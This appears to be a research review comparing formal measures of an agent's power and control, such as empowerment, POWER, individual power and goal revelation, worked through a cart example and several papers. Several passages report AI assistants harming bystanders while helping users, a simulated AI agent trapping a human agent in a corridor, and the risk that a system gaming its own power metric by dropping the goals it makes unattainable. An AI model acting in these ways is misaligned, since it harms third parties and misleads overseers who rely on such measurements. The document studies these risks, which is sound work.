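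Turner and colleagues prove that, in many systems, keeping more options open gives an agent more POWER and is also the best choice for most reward functions. But the best choice for most reward functions sometimes leads to less POWER. In one of their examples, an agent can step to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The step to the second state is better for two thirds of the reward functions, because for those the other route is a detour.

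POWER also assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which policy it is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, the agent can reach five end states, but only two of its astronomically many actions lead to two of those states. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that hasn't found the two rare actions scores 3/4, and one that knows everything scores 5/6. On the cart with the rewired lever, A's POWER is 3/4 under the original definition. If A doesn't know about the rewiring, its POWER under the second version is 1/2, the same as if the lever were disconnected.

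*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extends POWER to several agents by holding the other agents' strategies fixed and averaging the best reward the agent could then get. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project, where a person has the most power if the team does everything they want and the least if it sabotages them. On the calm cart, A's POWER is 3/4 if B idles and 1/2 if B cancels every push. If B knew A's rewards and helped, the two could reach whichever of five positions was best for A, and A's POWER would be 5/6.

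A later note on the post says it is a mistake to treat reward functions as statements of a system's goals, because rewards in training adjust its behaviour without specifying what it should pursue. This is a reason not to read POWER as a prediction of what a trained system will pursue. The objection matters less if R only describes what an agent might be trying to do.

### Counting the goals an agent can attain

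Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build the agent's mistakes into the measure from the start. They wrote it for people who live alongside an AI system, but the formulas work for any agent. A goal g is a set of states, and the agent attains it by reaching any one of them. The agent's capability for g is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

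This is the probability of attaining g, reduced by a factor γ for each step it takes. The expectation relies on a model of how the agent would actually behave if it were pursuing g, and of how everyone else behaves. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in a chosen family:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If an agent can attain any one of k goals with certainty, its individual power is log₂ k bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the paper, describes its version of this measure as the effective number of goals a human can achieve.

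Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from requirements that they think any such measure should meet:

- Power rises with every capability. It doesn't depend on the names of the goals, and adding a goal that the agent can't reach makes no difference. Along with a technical independence condition, this means that power depends on a sum with one term per goal.
- Shifting some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This forces the exponent ζ to be greater than 1.
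- Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives the agent more power. This is why each term is a simple power of C.
- If an agent acts in two unconnected systems, its power in both together is the sum of its power in each. This forces the logarithm.

The reliability requirement can change how much power an agent is measured to have. An agent that can attain two goals for certain has 1 bit. An agent with an even chance of attaining each of four goals also has 1 bit if ζ = 1, but 0 bits if ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour. Whether four even chances are worth less than two certainties is a value judgement, and the axioms make it explicit. The axioms constrain the capability formula less, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form that satisfied the axioms.

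The table compares the measures over one round of the cart with B idle. The goals are the five end positions from −2 to 2, ζ is 2, and there is no discount for delay. For POWER, every position has a random reward and the brakes lock after the round.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| Steady wind of +2 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 1 bit |
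| Random wind | 0.67 bits | 0.59 | −0.85 bits |
| Calm day, lever reversed without A's knowledge | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 0 bits |
| Calm day, lever disconnected | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The steady wind doesn't change A's empowerment, but it carries the cart past most of the positions on the list, so A can attain only two of the five goals. In the random wind, A has a one in three chance of hitting whichever of the five positions it aims for. The squares of these five chances add up to 5/9, and the figure is negative because this is less than the 1 that a single certain goal would contribute. Heitzig and Potham normally avoid negative figures by requiring every state to belong to some goal, so the agent always attains at least one.

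More options can even reduce individual power, because people make mistakes when they have too much to choose from. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and a person is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With ζ = 2, individual power peaks at 1.09 bits with about six options. With twenty options it falls to 0.65 bits, while empowerment rises from 2.58 to 4.32 bits.

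Heitzig and Potham prove that in a one-step choice, individual power is at least as large as empowerment if ζ = 1, there is one goal per outcome and the agent is perfectly rational. In the random wind, for example, individual power is 0.74 bits and empowerment is 0.67 bits. The inequality no longer holds once the agent makes mistakes.

Individual power has a serious weakness as a measure of control because it gives an agent credit for goals that would be met anyway. Suppose the family contains every non-empty set of the five end positions, such as "the cart ends at 0 or 1". There are 31 such goals. On a calm day A can attain 28 of them, so its individual power is 4.81 bits. If the lever is disconnected, the cart stays at 0 and 16 goals are still met, so A has 4 bits of individual power although it can't move the cart at all. An investigator could subtract these 4 bits from the 4.81, leaving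 0.81 bits, but would have to justify that baseline like any other.

### What a trajectory reveals about the goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. Suppose an agent has one of N goals, each equally likely, and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. An observer knows how the agent would pursue each goal but not which one it has. Goal revelation is the average number of bits that the observer learns about the goal G by watching the trajectory ξ:

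$$\mathrm{Rev}(s)=I(G;\xi\mid s)=H(G\mid s)-H(G\mid \xi,s)$$

The trajectory can reveal at most log₂ N bits about which of N possible goals the agent has. It reveals nothing if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, or if its behaviour has no effect on the states. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the trajectory reveals at most one bit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then prove a chain of inequalities:

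$$B(s)\;\le\;\mathrm{Rev}(s)\;\le\;I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

B is a lower bound computed from individual power. The other two terms are the directed information from the agent's actions to the trajectory and the agent's empowerment over that trajectory.

The floor comes from a guessing game. The observer watches the trajectory and guesses whichever goal it satisfies. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals, there is never more than one candidate. The guess is right at least as often as the agent attains its goal, which the average capability bounds from below. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this success rate into a minimum number of bits. If e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N is the highest possible error rate, then

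$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If e is no better than random guessing, the floor is zero. To keep goals from overlapping, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count only the first target the agent reaches, so an agent that passes through another target on the way counts as failing. That makes the floor lower than it might be.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the agent's goal can affect the trajectory only through the agent's actions. Any difference between the two comes from variation in the actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as random exploration. If the agent pursues each goal without randomness, the two quantities are equal.

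The last step holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, including the agent's actual behaviour.

The next table works out the chain for the cart. A aims for an end position of −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the floor uses ζ = 1.

| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calm round | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
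| One round in a random wind | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Random wind, then a calm round in which A corrects for it | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 2.25 |
| One calm round, lever reversed without A's knowledge | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Effective empowerment was zero for an agent with one fixed purpose. Goal revelation helps with this problem because the goal varies from one period to the next, so the steady pursuit of each goal shows up as information. In the third row, A cancels the wind and still gets the full 1.58 bits. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that none of the quantities in the chain is the amount of control the agent exerted.

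The paper is a preprint, and its authors disclose that AI systems did much of the work. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, developed candidate results with one author, then drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code. That author steered the work and revised the prose, and other instances of Claude and Google's Gemini looked for errors. The authors take full responsibility for the result. The proofs rest on well-known inequalities, and anyone can check the two main counterexamples by hand, which gives readers some protection against mistakes.

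### Influence without success

More influence doesn't always mean more power to reach one's goals. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' first counterexample, a person is in a hall with four rooms, each a possible goal, and a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. The person has three steps and can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait.

An assistant decides which of these actions work. If it enables only the switches, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step (seven flips, or leaving the board alone). That makes 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Every attempt to enter a room fails, so goal revelation and every capability are zero. If the assistant enables only the doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter any. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. The person can reach every goal with certainty,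 and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore choose the useless board. Adding switches or steps makes its advantage as large as one likes.

However, the result depends on what the sensor registers. If it registers only which room the person is in, the board gives no empowerment and the doors still give 3.70 bits. But someone has to decide that the rooms matter and the switches don't, which is close to choosing a family of goals. The counterexample also concerns potential influence. If people with different goals keep trying the doors, their effective empowerment is zero with the board and 2 bits with the doors, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would pick the doors.

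In the other counterexample, a person has two possible goals. The interface delivers the intended one with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of reaching the intended goal falls from 0.9 to 0.

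| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches work, doors don't | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors work, switches don't | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| Two goals, correct wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 |
| Two goals, swapped wiring | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 |

(For the last two rows, empowerment assumes that the person can only pursue one goal or the other.)

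The floor B falls from 0.53 bits to 0 when the wires are swapped, as it should. Its exact value depends on ζ. For the correctly wired interface, raising ζ from 1 to 2 lowers the floor from 0.53 to 0.30 bits.

The swap does lasting damage only if the person never learns about it. Someone who notices can act as if they wanted the opposite and again succeed 90 per cent of the time, just as Riker's father asks his son for the opposite of what he wants. So empowerment and goal revelation measure something like the power a person could have after learning how the interface works, whereas individual power measures what they have with their present knowledge.

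### How often the measures disagree

The counterexamples show how much the measures can differ, but they are extreme cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation on 50,000 randomly generated states, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50. In each state the agent had eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, and for each goal the agent chose the action most likely to achieve it.

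Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The theorem guarantees this order, so finding it in every state is more a check on the code than on the theory. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the goal came from chance in the outcomes (1.69 bits on average), while only 0.14 bits came from different goals leading to the same action.

The same state out of 50 scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

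The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the systems grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the simulation favours agreement between the measures. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and nobody had swapped any wires. In a real system, most of what people can change may have nothing to do with their goals, and we can't infer from the figure of 57.8 per cent how well the measures would agree there.

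### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power requires knowing how an agent would fare with goals it may never have had, and logs of past behaviour don't contain this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor for goal revelation, which needs only two averages from the logs. One is P, the share of periods in which the agent achieved the goal it was pursuing. The other is K, the average number of goals that came true in a period, intended or not. If there are N equally likely goals, then K/N is the success rate that an agent would have by chance, and

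$$\mathrm{Rev}\;\ge\;P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

Suppose a system has eight possible goals, users achieve the one they are pursuing 90 per cent of the time, and two goals come true in an average period. The chance rate is 25 per cent, and the floor is 1.37 bits out of a possible 3.

This formula allows overlapping goals and gives no credit for goals that come true by themselves. For the cart with the disconnected lever and 31 goals, the success rate and the chance rate are both 16/31, so the floor is zero, whereas individual power was 4 bits.

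The floor also rises when people succeed less often than chance. For the interface with two goals, it is 0.65 bits with the correct wiring and 0.86 bits with the swapped wiring, so an investigator who tracked only this number would think the swap had improved the interface. Checking whether P is above or below K/N is therefore essential, and P alone already shows how often people reach their goals.

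The logs must also record which goal each person was pursuing, and the formula assumes that goals don't depend on what is about to happen anyway. Suppose A's lever is disconnected, but A can see which way the wind will blow and wants the cart to go that way. A gets its wish in every round. With three equally likely winds, the formula gives A 1.58 bits, even though A has no effect on the cart. People who learn to want only what they are going to get would produce the same kind of record.

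Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this floor to monitor how much power the users of a deployed system retain. They advise against training a system on it, because that would corrupt the measurement.

### Leaving goals out or choosing them

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, argue for leaving goals out of the measure. People may not know their own goals, may change them, or may act in ways that don't serve them, so their goals are hard to infer from behaviour. An assistant that infers the wrong goal can do real harm. A measure based on actions and states avoids this problem because it needs no model of what people want.

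They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of a person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states and that the person can reach every state. The hall with the switches meets neither condition, because all four goals concern the rooms rather than the board. The theorem therefore has little bearing on systems where people care about only a small part of what they can change, which probably includes most real systems.

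Goal-based measures can be calculated without knowing what a person actually wants. Individual power requires only a family of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, but both can change the result greatly. On the calm cart, A has 1.58 bits of individual power if the goals are the five end positions, 4.81 if they are all sets of those positions, and 1 bit if the only goals are "right of the start" and "not right of the start". If every goal requires the cart to be at 10 or beyond after one round, A's individual power is minus infinity. The model matters just as much. With the reversed lever, A's individual power fell from 1.58 bits to 0 only because the model included A's ignorance.

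These choices are especially risky if the system that affects people's power also computes the measure. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of human behaviour, which would lead to wishful thinking. For instance, an assistant might leave out the goals that it makes unattainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a system could game the choice of goals.

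Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the system starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually gives more weight to the ones they seem to have. A board of useless switches would then add little to a person's measured power, but the system would again have to infer goals from behaviour. Measured power would also depend on what the person had tried to do before. If they gave up a goal because it was out of reach, that goal would count for less and less, so its loss would barely lower their measured power.

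## Does one agent's gain in control come at another's expense?

One agent's gain in control sometimes has to come at another's expense. On the continuous cart that A and B push with equal power, either agent alone could put 1 bit of information into the final position. Together they can put in only 1.40 bits, so they can't both put in a full bit.

This follows from the chain rule for mutual information, which splits what the position Y reveals about both agents' pushes into two parts:

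$$I(A,B;Y)=I(A;Y)+I(B;Y\mid A)$$

The first part is what Y reveals about A's pushes to someone who doesn't know B's, which is 0.40 bits. The second is what Y reveals about B's pushes to someone who already knows A's, which is 1 bit. The total is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac74+\tfrac12\log_2 4=\tfrac12\log_2 7\approx1.40\text{ bits}$$

The 7 is the variance of the reading, with 3 from A, 3 from B and 1 from the error. Agents who choose their pushes independently can't make this variance larger with the power they have.

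Communication engineers call a channel with several senders and one receiver a multiple access channel. *To Decode the Interference or To Consider it as Noise* (2007) gives the general rule that any group of senders can convey at most what a receiver could learn from their signals if it already knew the other senders' signals. For the cart, each agent can convey at most 1 bit, and the two together at most 1.40 bits. If A conveys its full bit, at most 0.40 bits are left for B, and an even split gives each agent 0.70 bits. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) treats this trade-off between senders as the key aspect of the problem.

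One agent's gain needn't equal the other's loss, however. Suppose A starts pushing twice as hard, which raises its power from 1 to 4, and each agent again treats the other's pushes as noise. A's empowerment rises from 0.40 to 1 bit, while B's falls from 0.40 to 0.15, so A gains more than twice as much as B loses. B loses control even though it pushes as hard as before and A does nothing to it directly.

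The limit applies only while both agents are using their options. If either agent holds still, the other has a full bit of control, as with the two switches of the staircase lamp.

Agents who act on separate parts of a system face no such limit. If A and B each push their own cart, each has 1 bit and the two positions together carry 2. Between these extremes, the conflict depends on how strongly the parts affect each other. If half of each push by B also reaches A's cart, A has 0.72 bits. If the whole push reaches it, A is back to 0.40. Shah and colleagues studied an intermediate case, two pendulums joined by a tendon.

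### Being shaped by others

Agents can also control each other. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as how far its observations shape its actions. They measure it by directed information, but from observations to actions:

$$\mathfrak P=\max_{e}\, I(\mathbf O\to\mathbf A)$$

Here **O** is the sequence of observations, **A** is the sequence of actions, and e ranges over the environments the agent might face. This version of directed information also allows the observations and actions to come from different periods. An agent has no plasticity if it follows a fixed schedule, or if its environment is completely predictable, because then nothing it observes could have turned out differently.

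An agent receives observations and returns actions, and its environment does the reverse. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore turns one into the other, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If the environment consists of one other agent, the plasticity of each is the empowerment of the other. For example, when A pushes left or right equally often, the B that copies 90 per cent of A's pushes has a plasticity of 0.53 bits, which is also A's influence on B.

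Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob. Having more chips gives Alice more empowerment because she can place more different bets. Bob then has more to respond to, so his potential plasticity rises too. But if Bob ignored her bets, she would have no empowerment over him.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't have the most of both at once. The mutual information between actions and observations splits exactly into the part that flows from actions to observations and the part that flows back. Since the total has a ceiling, so does the sum. Over n steps, with |𝒜| possible actions and |𝒪| possible observations,

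$$\mathfrak E+\mathfrak P\le n\log_2\min(|\mathcal A|,|\mathcal O|)$$

(Abel and colleagues print n − 1 instead of n, but an agent can already convey a bit in a single step.)

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns calling heads or tails, ten times each. The information flowing between them, counting both directions, can total at most 10 bits. If Alice calls at random and Bob repeats each call, all 10 bits flow from Alice to Bob. If they swap roles halfway through, about 5 bits flow each way. So two agents can't both fully control each other over the same period, although each can control the other for part of it.

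However, one agent can gain control without the other losing any if the pair is below the theorem's limit on how much two agents can control each other. If Alice and Bob each only repeat the other's last call, all twenty calls are the same and only the first carries any information, for a total of 1 bit. Both could gain influence by sometimes making a call of their own. Most pairs of agents probably operate well below the limit.

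Another example from Abel and colleagues involves an agent and its world rather than two agents. A mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The lever works more reliably in each room further right, and in the last one the mouse controls the light completely. The mouse learns the most in the leftmost room, where it controls nothing, and learns nothing more about the coin in the last room, where it has the most empowerment.

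### Helping one person and hindering another

Neither limit shows how often one agent's gain costs another in practice. Yang and colleagues studied this with an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, pursues their own goals in the same place. They measure the bystander's effective empowerment over the next H steps at every moment of a run, and add up the values with a discount γ:

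$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(\text{bystander's next }H\text{ actions};\,S_{t+H}\mid S_t)\Big]$$

Bystander disempowerment is the difference that the assistant's learned policy π makes compared with a reference policy:

$$D=J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. This can happen even if every state remains reachable. For example, a passenger may still end up anywhere in town, but the passenger's choices make no difference if somebody else always decides where to drive.

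Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's, such as closing a passage that only the bystander needs, if that helps the user. The bystander loses overall if the learned assistant takes such actions often enough, compared with the reference, that the bystander's losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other actions. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the losses outweigh the gains, and the proof doesn't require that the user benefit. Only experiments can show how often the theorem's conditions hold.

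Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal square, score a point on arrival and then get a new goal. A box in the way blocks them. The assistant has one of four levels of ability, with 100 layouts for each.

The assistants were trained for two objectives. Under empowerment maximisation, the assistant tries to increase the user's empowerment three steps ahead. Under goal inference, it works out the user's goal and helps the user reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander. The reference policy is an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the learned assistant disempowered the bystander.

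| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

(The caption of the original table says that the assistant disempowers the "user", but the text makes clear that it means the bystander.)

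The two objectives gave similar results for the two weaker assistants, with no statistically significant differences, but the differences for the two stronger assistants were highly significant. A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

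The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. With goal inference, the rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, and the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think this is because the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress. With empowerment maximisation, the rate was slightly lower than without freezing. Under this objective, the assistant computes the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random, so its calculation already allows for the bystander's movements and it has less reason to prevent them. This explanation fits the results but is a hypothesis.

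The other ways of hindering the bystander were less direct. In the layouts with the most disempowerment, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it, although this didn't happen in every training run.

These rates show that an assistant can often do worse for a bystander than random behaviour would, and that the assistant's objective strongly affects how often this happens. Except for the 96 per cent, they don't show that helping a user usually harms a bystander. Most are near or below 50 per cent, which is about the rate we would see if assistants were equally likely to raise and lower the bystander's empowerment. The definition also counts any fall in empowerment, however small.

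The rates also depend on the reference policy. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander, but it wouldn't count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. A random assistant also moves boxes into people's way, so some assistants that look harmless in the table might look harmful compared with an idle one.

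A more serious problem is that the experiments don't fully measure what the definition describes. The definition uses the assistant's actual policy, but the procedure that estimates empowerment varies the bystander's first move and then assumes that everyone else, including the assistant, acts at random. The assistant's learned policy affects the result only through the situations it leads to.

The estimate can miss a loss of control, as the cart example shows. Suppose C is a bystander who pushes −1, 0 or +1 at random on a calm day, and the assistant always cancels C's push. By the definition, C has 0 bits, down from 0.61 bits when the assistant pushes at random. The estimate would be 0.61 bits in both cases, so it would show no loss. Such an estimate detects a trapped bystander but may miss one whom the assistant obstructs only after seeing each move. The true rates could therefore be higher.

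### Protecting the bystander

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts, a far higher share than in the random layouts. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

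Across the 106 layouts, the bystander also scored more points, but the user scored significantly fewer. In one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the user lost part of the assistant's benefit, but both people were still better off than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and note that the measure doesn't determine whose control should come first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

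Yang and colleagues also simplify the bystander, who keeps following the same kind of route plan however often the assistant gets in the way. A real person might learn to avoid the assistant, complain to the user, or find an assistant of their own.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

With capability-based measures, we can similarly ask whether the situations that give one agent more power are bad for the other. Stavrianos extended POWER to several agents partly to formalise the intuition that most agents will fight over resources once they are advanced enough. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tested the relationship in small simulated worlds, measuring an agent's POWER as the average reward it can expect over many possible goals.

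The simulations have two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system. The human agent first learns a policy for each possible reward function. The researchers then freeze those policies and let the AI agent learn the best response to each one. This represents an AI system that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. The two agents' rewards are statistically unrelated.

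In the main experiment, the agents move through a maze with 31 open cells. Harris and simonsdsuo computed both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and then correlated the two sets of values. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
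| Far-sighted agents (discount 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although neither agent has any interest in harming the other. Short-sighted agents conflict slightly less when they can't share a cell. They get in each other's way and both lose POWER when they stand side by side, so they have a common interest in keeping apart.

For far-sighted agents, the same rule makes the conflict worse. The AI agent has the most POWER when the human agent is in the maze's dead-end corridor and the AI agent is close enough to block the exit. The human agent has much less POWER in these positions. The researchers noticed, in runs they don't show, that this advantage appeared rather suddenly once the discount factor rose somewhat above 0.9.

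The agents conflict even when they can pass through each other, because each reward function assigns a random number to every combination of their positions. Whenever the AI agent moves, the human agent's rewards change, even if the two are at opposite ends of the maze. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and they could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other stood, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore result from how the researchers assigned rewards. The corridor is better evidence of a conflict that could arise elsewhere, because blocking an exit restricts the other agent regardless of which rewards it could get on the far side.

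The human agent learned its policies before the AI agent had learned anything, and those policies were then frozen. Its POWER in these experiments is therefore the reward it gets with policies that may no longer be suitable, not the most it could achieve. A person who could adapt might lose less. But two agents who always receive identical rewards have identical POWER in every position, so they gain or lose it together.

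### Small losses that add up

In all these experiments, one assistant or AI agent affects one other agent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when AI systems affect a whole society over a long time. In the conference version, *Position* (2025), they argue that AI could gradually weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and states as it replaces human labour and thinking. They don't assume that AI systems suddenly seize control.

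*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, gives the central reason. Economies and states serve people largely because they need people, and that reason weakens once human thinking is no longer useful. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes a similar point about culture. Cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but this constraint disappears if AI can do all the work.

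The losses could also reinforce each other, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural changes affect politics and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

The shared cart illustrates the first step. When A doubled its pushes, B's empowerment fell from 0.40 to 0.15 bits, although B could still do everything it had done before. People could likewise keep their votes, savings and legal rights while these had less and less effect on what happened. But the calculation treats A's pushes as unrelated to B's. An agent that follows another's lead can increase the other's empowerment, as B did when it copied A's pushes in the random wind.

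A comment in the discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility addresses. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct and redirect it. People who noticed that they were losing influence could tell corrigible systems to help them regain it, or ask to be warned before the loss became serious. The growing abilities of AI would then add to people's control.

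The comment it answers argued that technical success would be necessary but not sufficient. According to the comment, rivalry between countries already drives much of AI development, and the people closest to that development overestimate their control over it. Each country might be able to redirect its own systems but still feel unable to slow down while its rivals pressed ahead.

So the disagreement is partly about whether controlling each system is enough to control what all the systems do together. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it is, because the assistants in their study harmed bystanders while trying to help their own users. Even if users could correct such an assistant at any time, they might have no reason to, and the harmed bystanders couldn't correct it themselves.

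## What has been measured among language models and people?

The cart example gives every probability, but investigators studying language models, people and websites have to estimate them from a limited number of observations. A small sample can make an agent with no control appear to have a lot.

### How small samples look like control

Suppose A's lever is disconnected. A picks one of its 27 sequences of three pushes at random, and the wind takes the cart to one of seven positions. The mutual information between the two is zero. An investigator who records 100 trials has to fill a table of 27 × 7 = 189 cells with 100 observations. Each sequence occurs only three or four times, so it seems to favour the few positions where the cart happened to end up. With K sequences, M outcomes and N trials, the usual formula for the average false reading in bits is

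$$\text{bias}\approx\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

This gives about 0.11 bits for 1,000 trials and 1.1 bits for 100. A working lever on a calm day would give 2.53 bits if A chose its sequences at random, so after 100 trials the disconnected lever scores nearly half as high as a working one. The error is upward on average because mutual information can't be negative, so chance patterns never cancel out. Searching for the maximum, as empowerment requires, increases the error because it gives more weight to actions whose outcomes happened to stand out.

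Investigators can check for this error by shuffling the recorded sequences among the trials and repeating the calculation. Shuffling destroys any real connection, so any information still measured is false. Investigators can also use methods that estimate fewer numbers. For example, the lower bound on goal revelation that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived for interaction logs requires only two averages.

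Text is an extreme case, because hardly any sentence occurs twice. If every action and every outcome in 100 trials is a different text, counting gives an estimate of log₂ 100 bits, or about 6.64, whether or not the actions had any effect.

### Empowerment of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of its situation and chooses an action, such as clicking a link. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced a method called EELMA that estimates such an agent's effective empowerment from records of its runs. It replaces counting with a guessing task:

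1. Take an observation from a run, the action that followed, and an observation from a randomly chosen later moment.
2. Convert each text into a short list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" come out nearly the same.
3. Train a network to pick the real later observation out of a line-up that also contains observations from other runs, using only the present observation.
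4. Train it to do the same when it also knows the action.
5. Subtract the score that the real later observation gets in step 3 from its score in step 4, and average over many examples.

If knowing the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action carries a lot of information about it.

Estimators of this type are called variational. Counting tends to overstate mutual information, but a line-up tends to understate it, because a poorly trained network misses real connections and because the estimate from a line-up of K candidates can't exceed log₂ K bits (3 bits for eight candidates). But EELMA subtracts one score from another, and the difference between two underestimates can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some error can remain.

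Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games small enough to compute the true values directly. The games were a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, direct counting was typically off by 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA. An error of 0.13 bits is still large for a single state, because agents in the puzzle averaged only about 0.3 bits.

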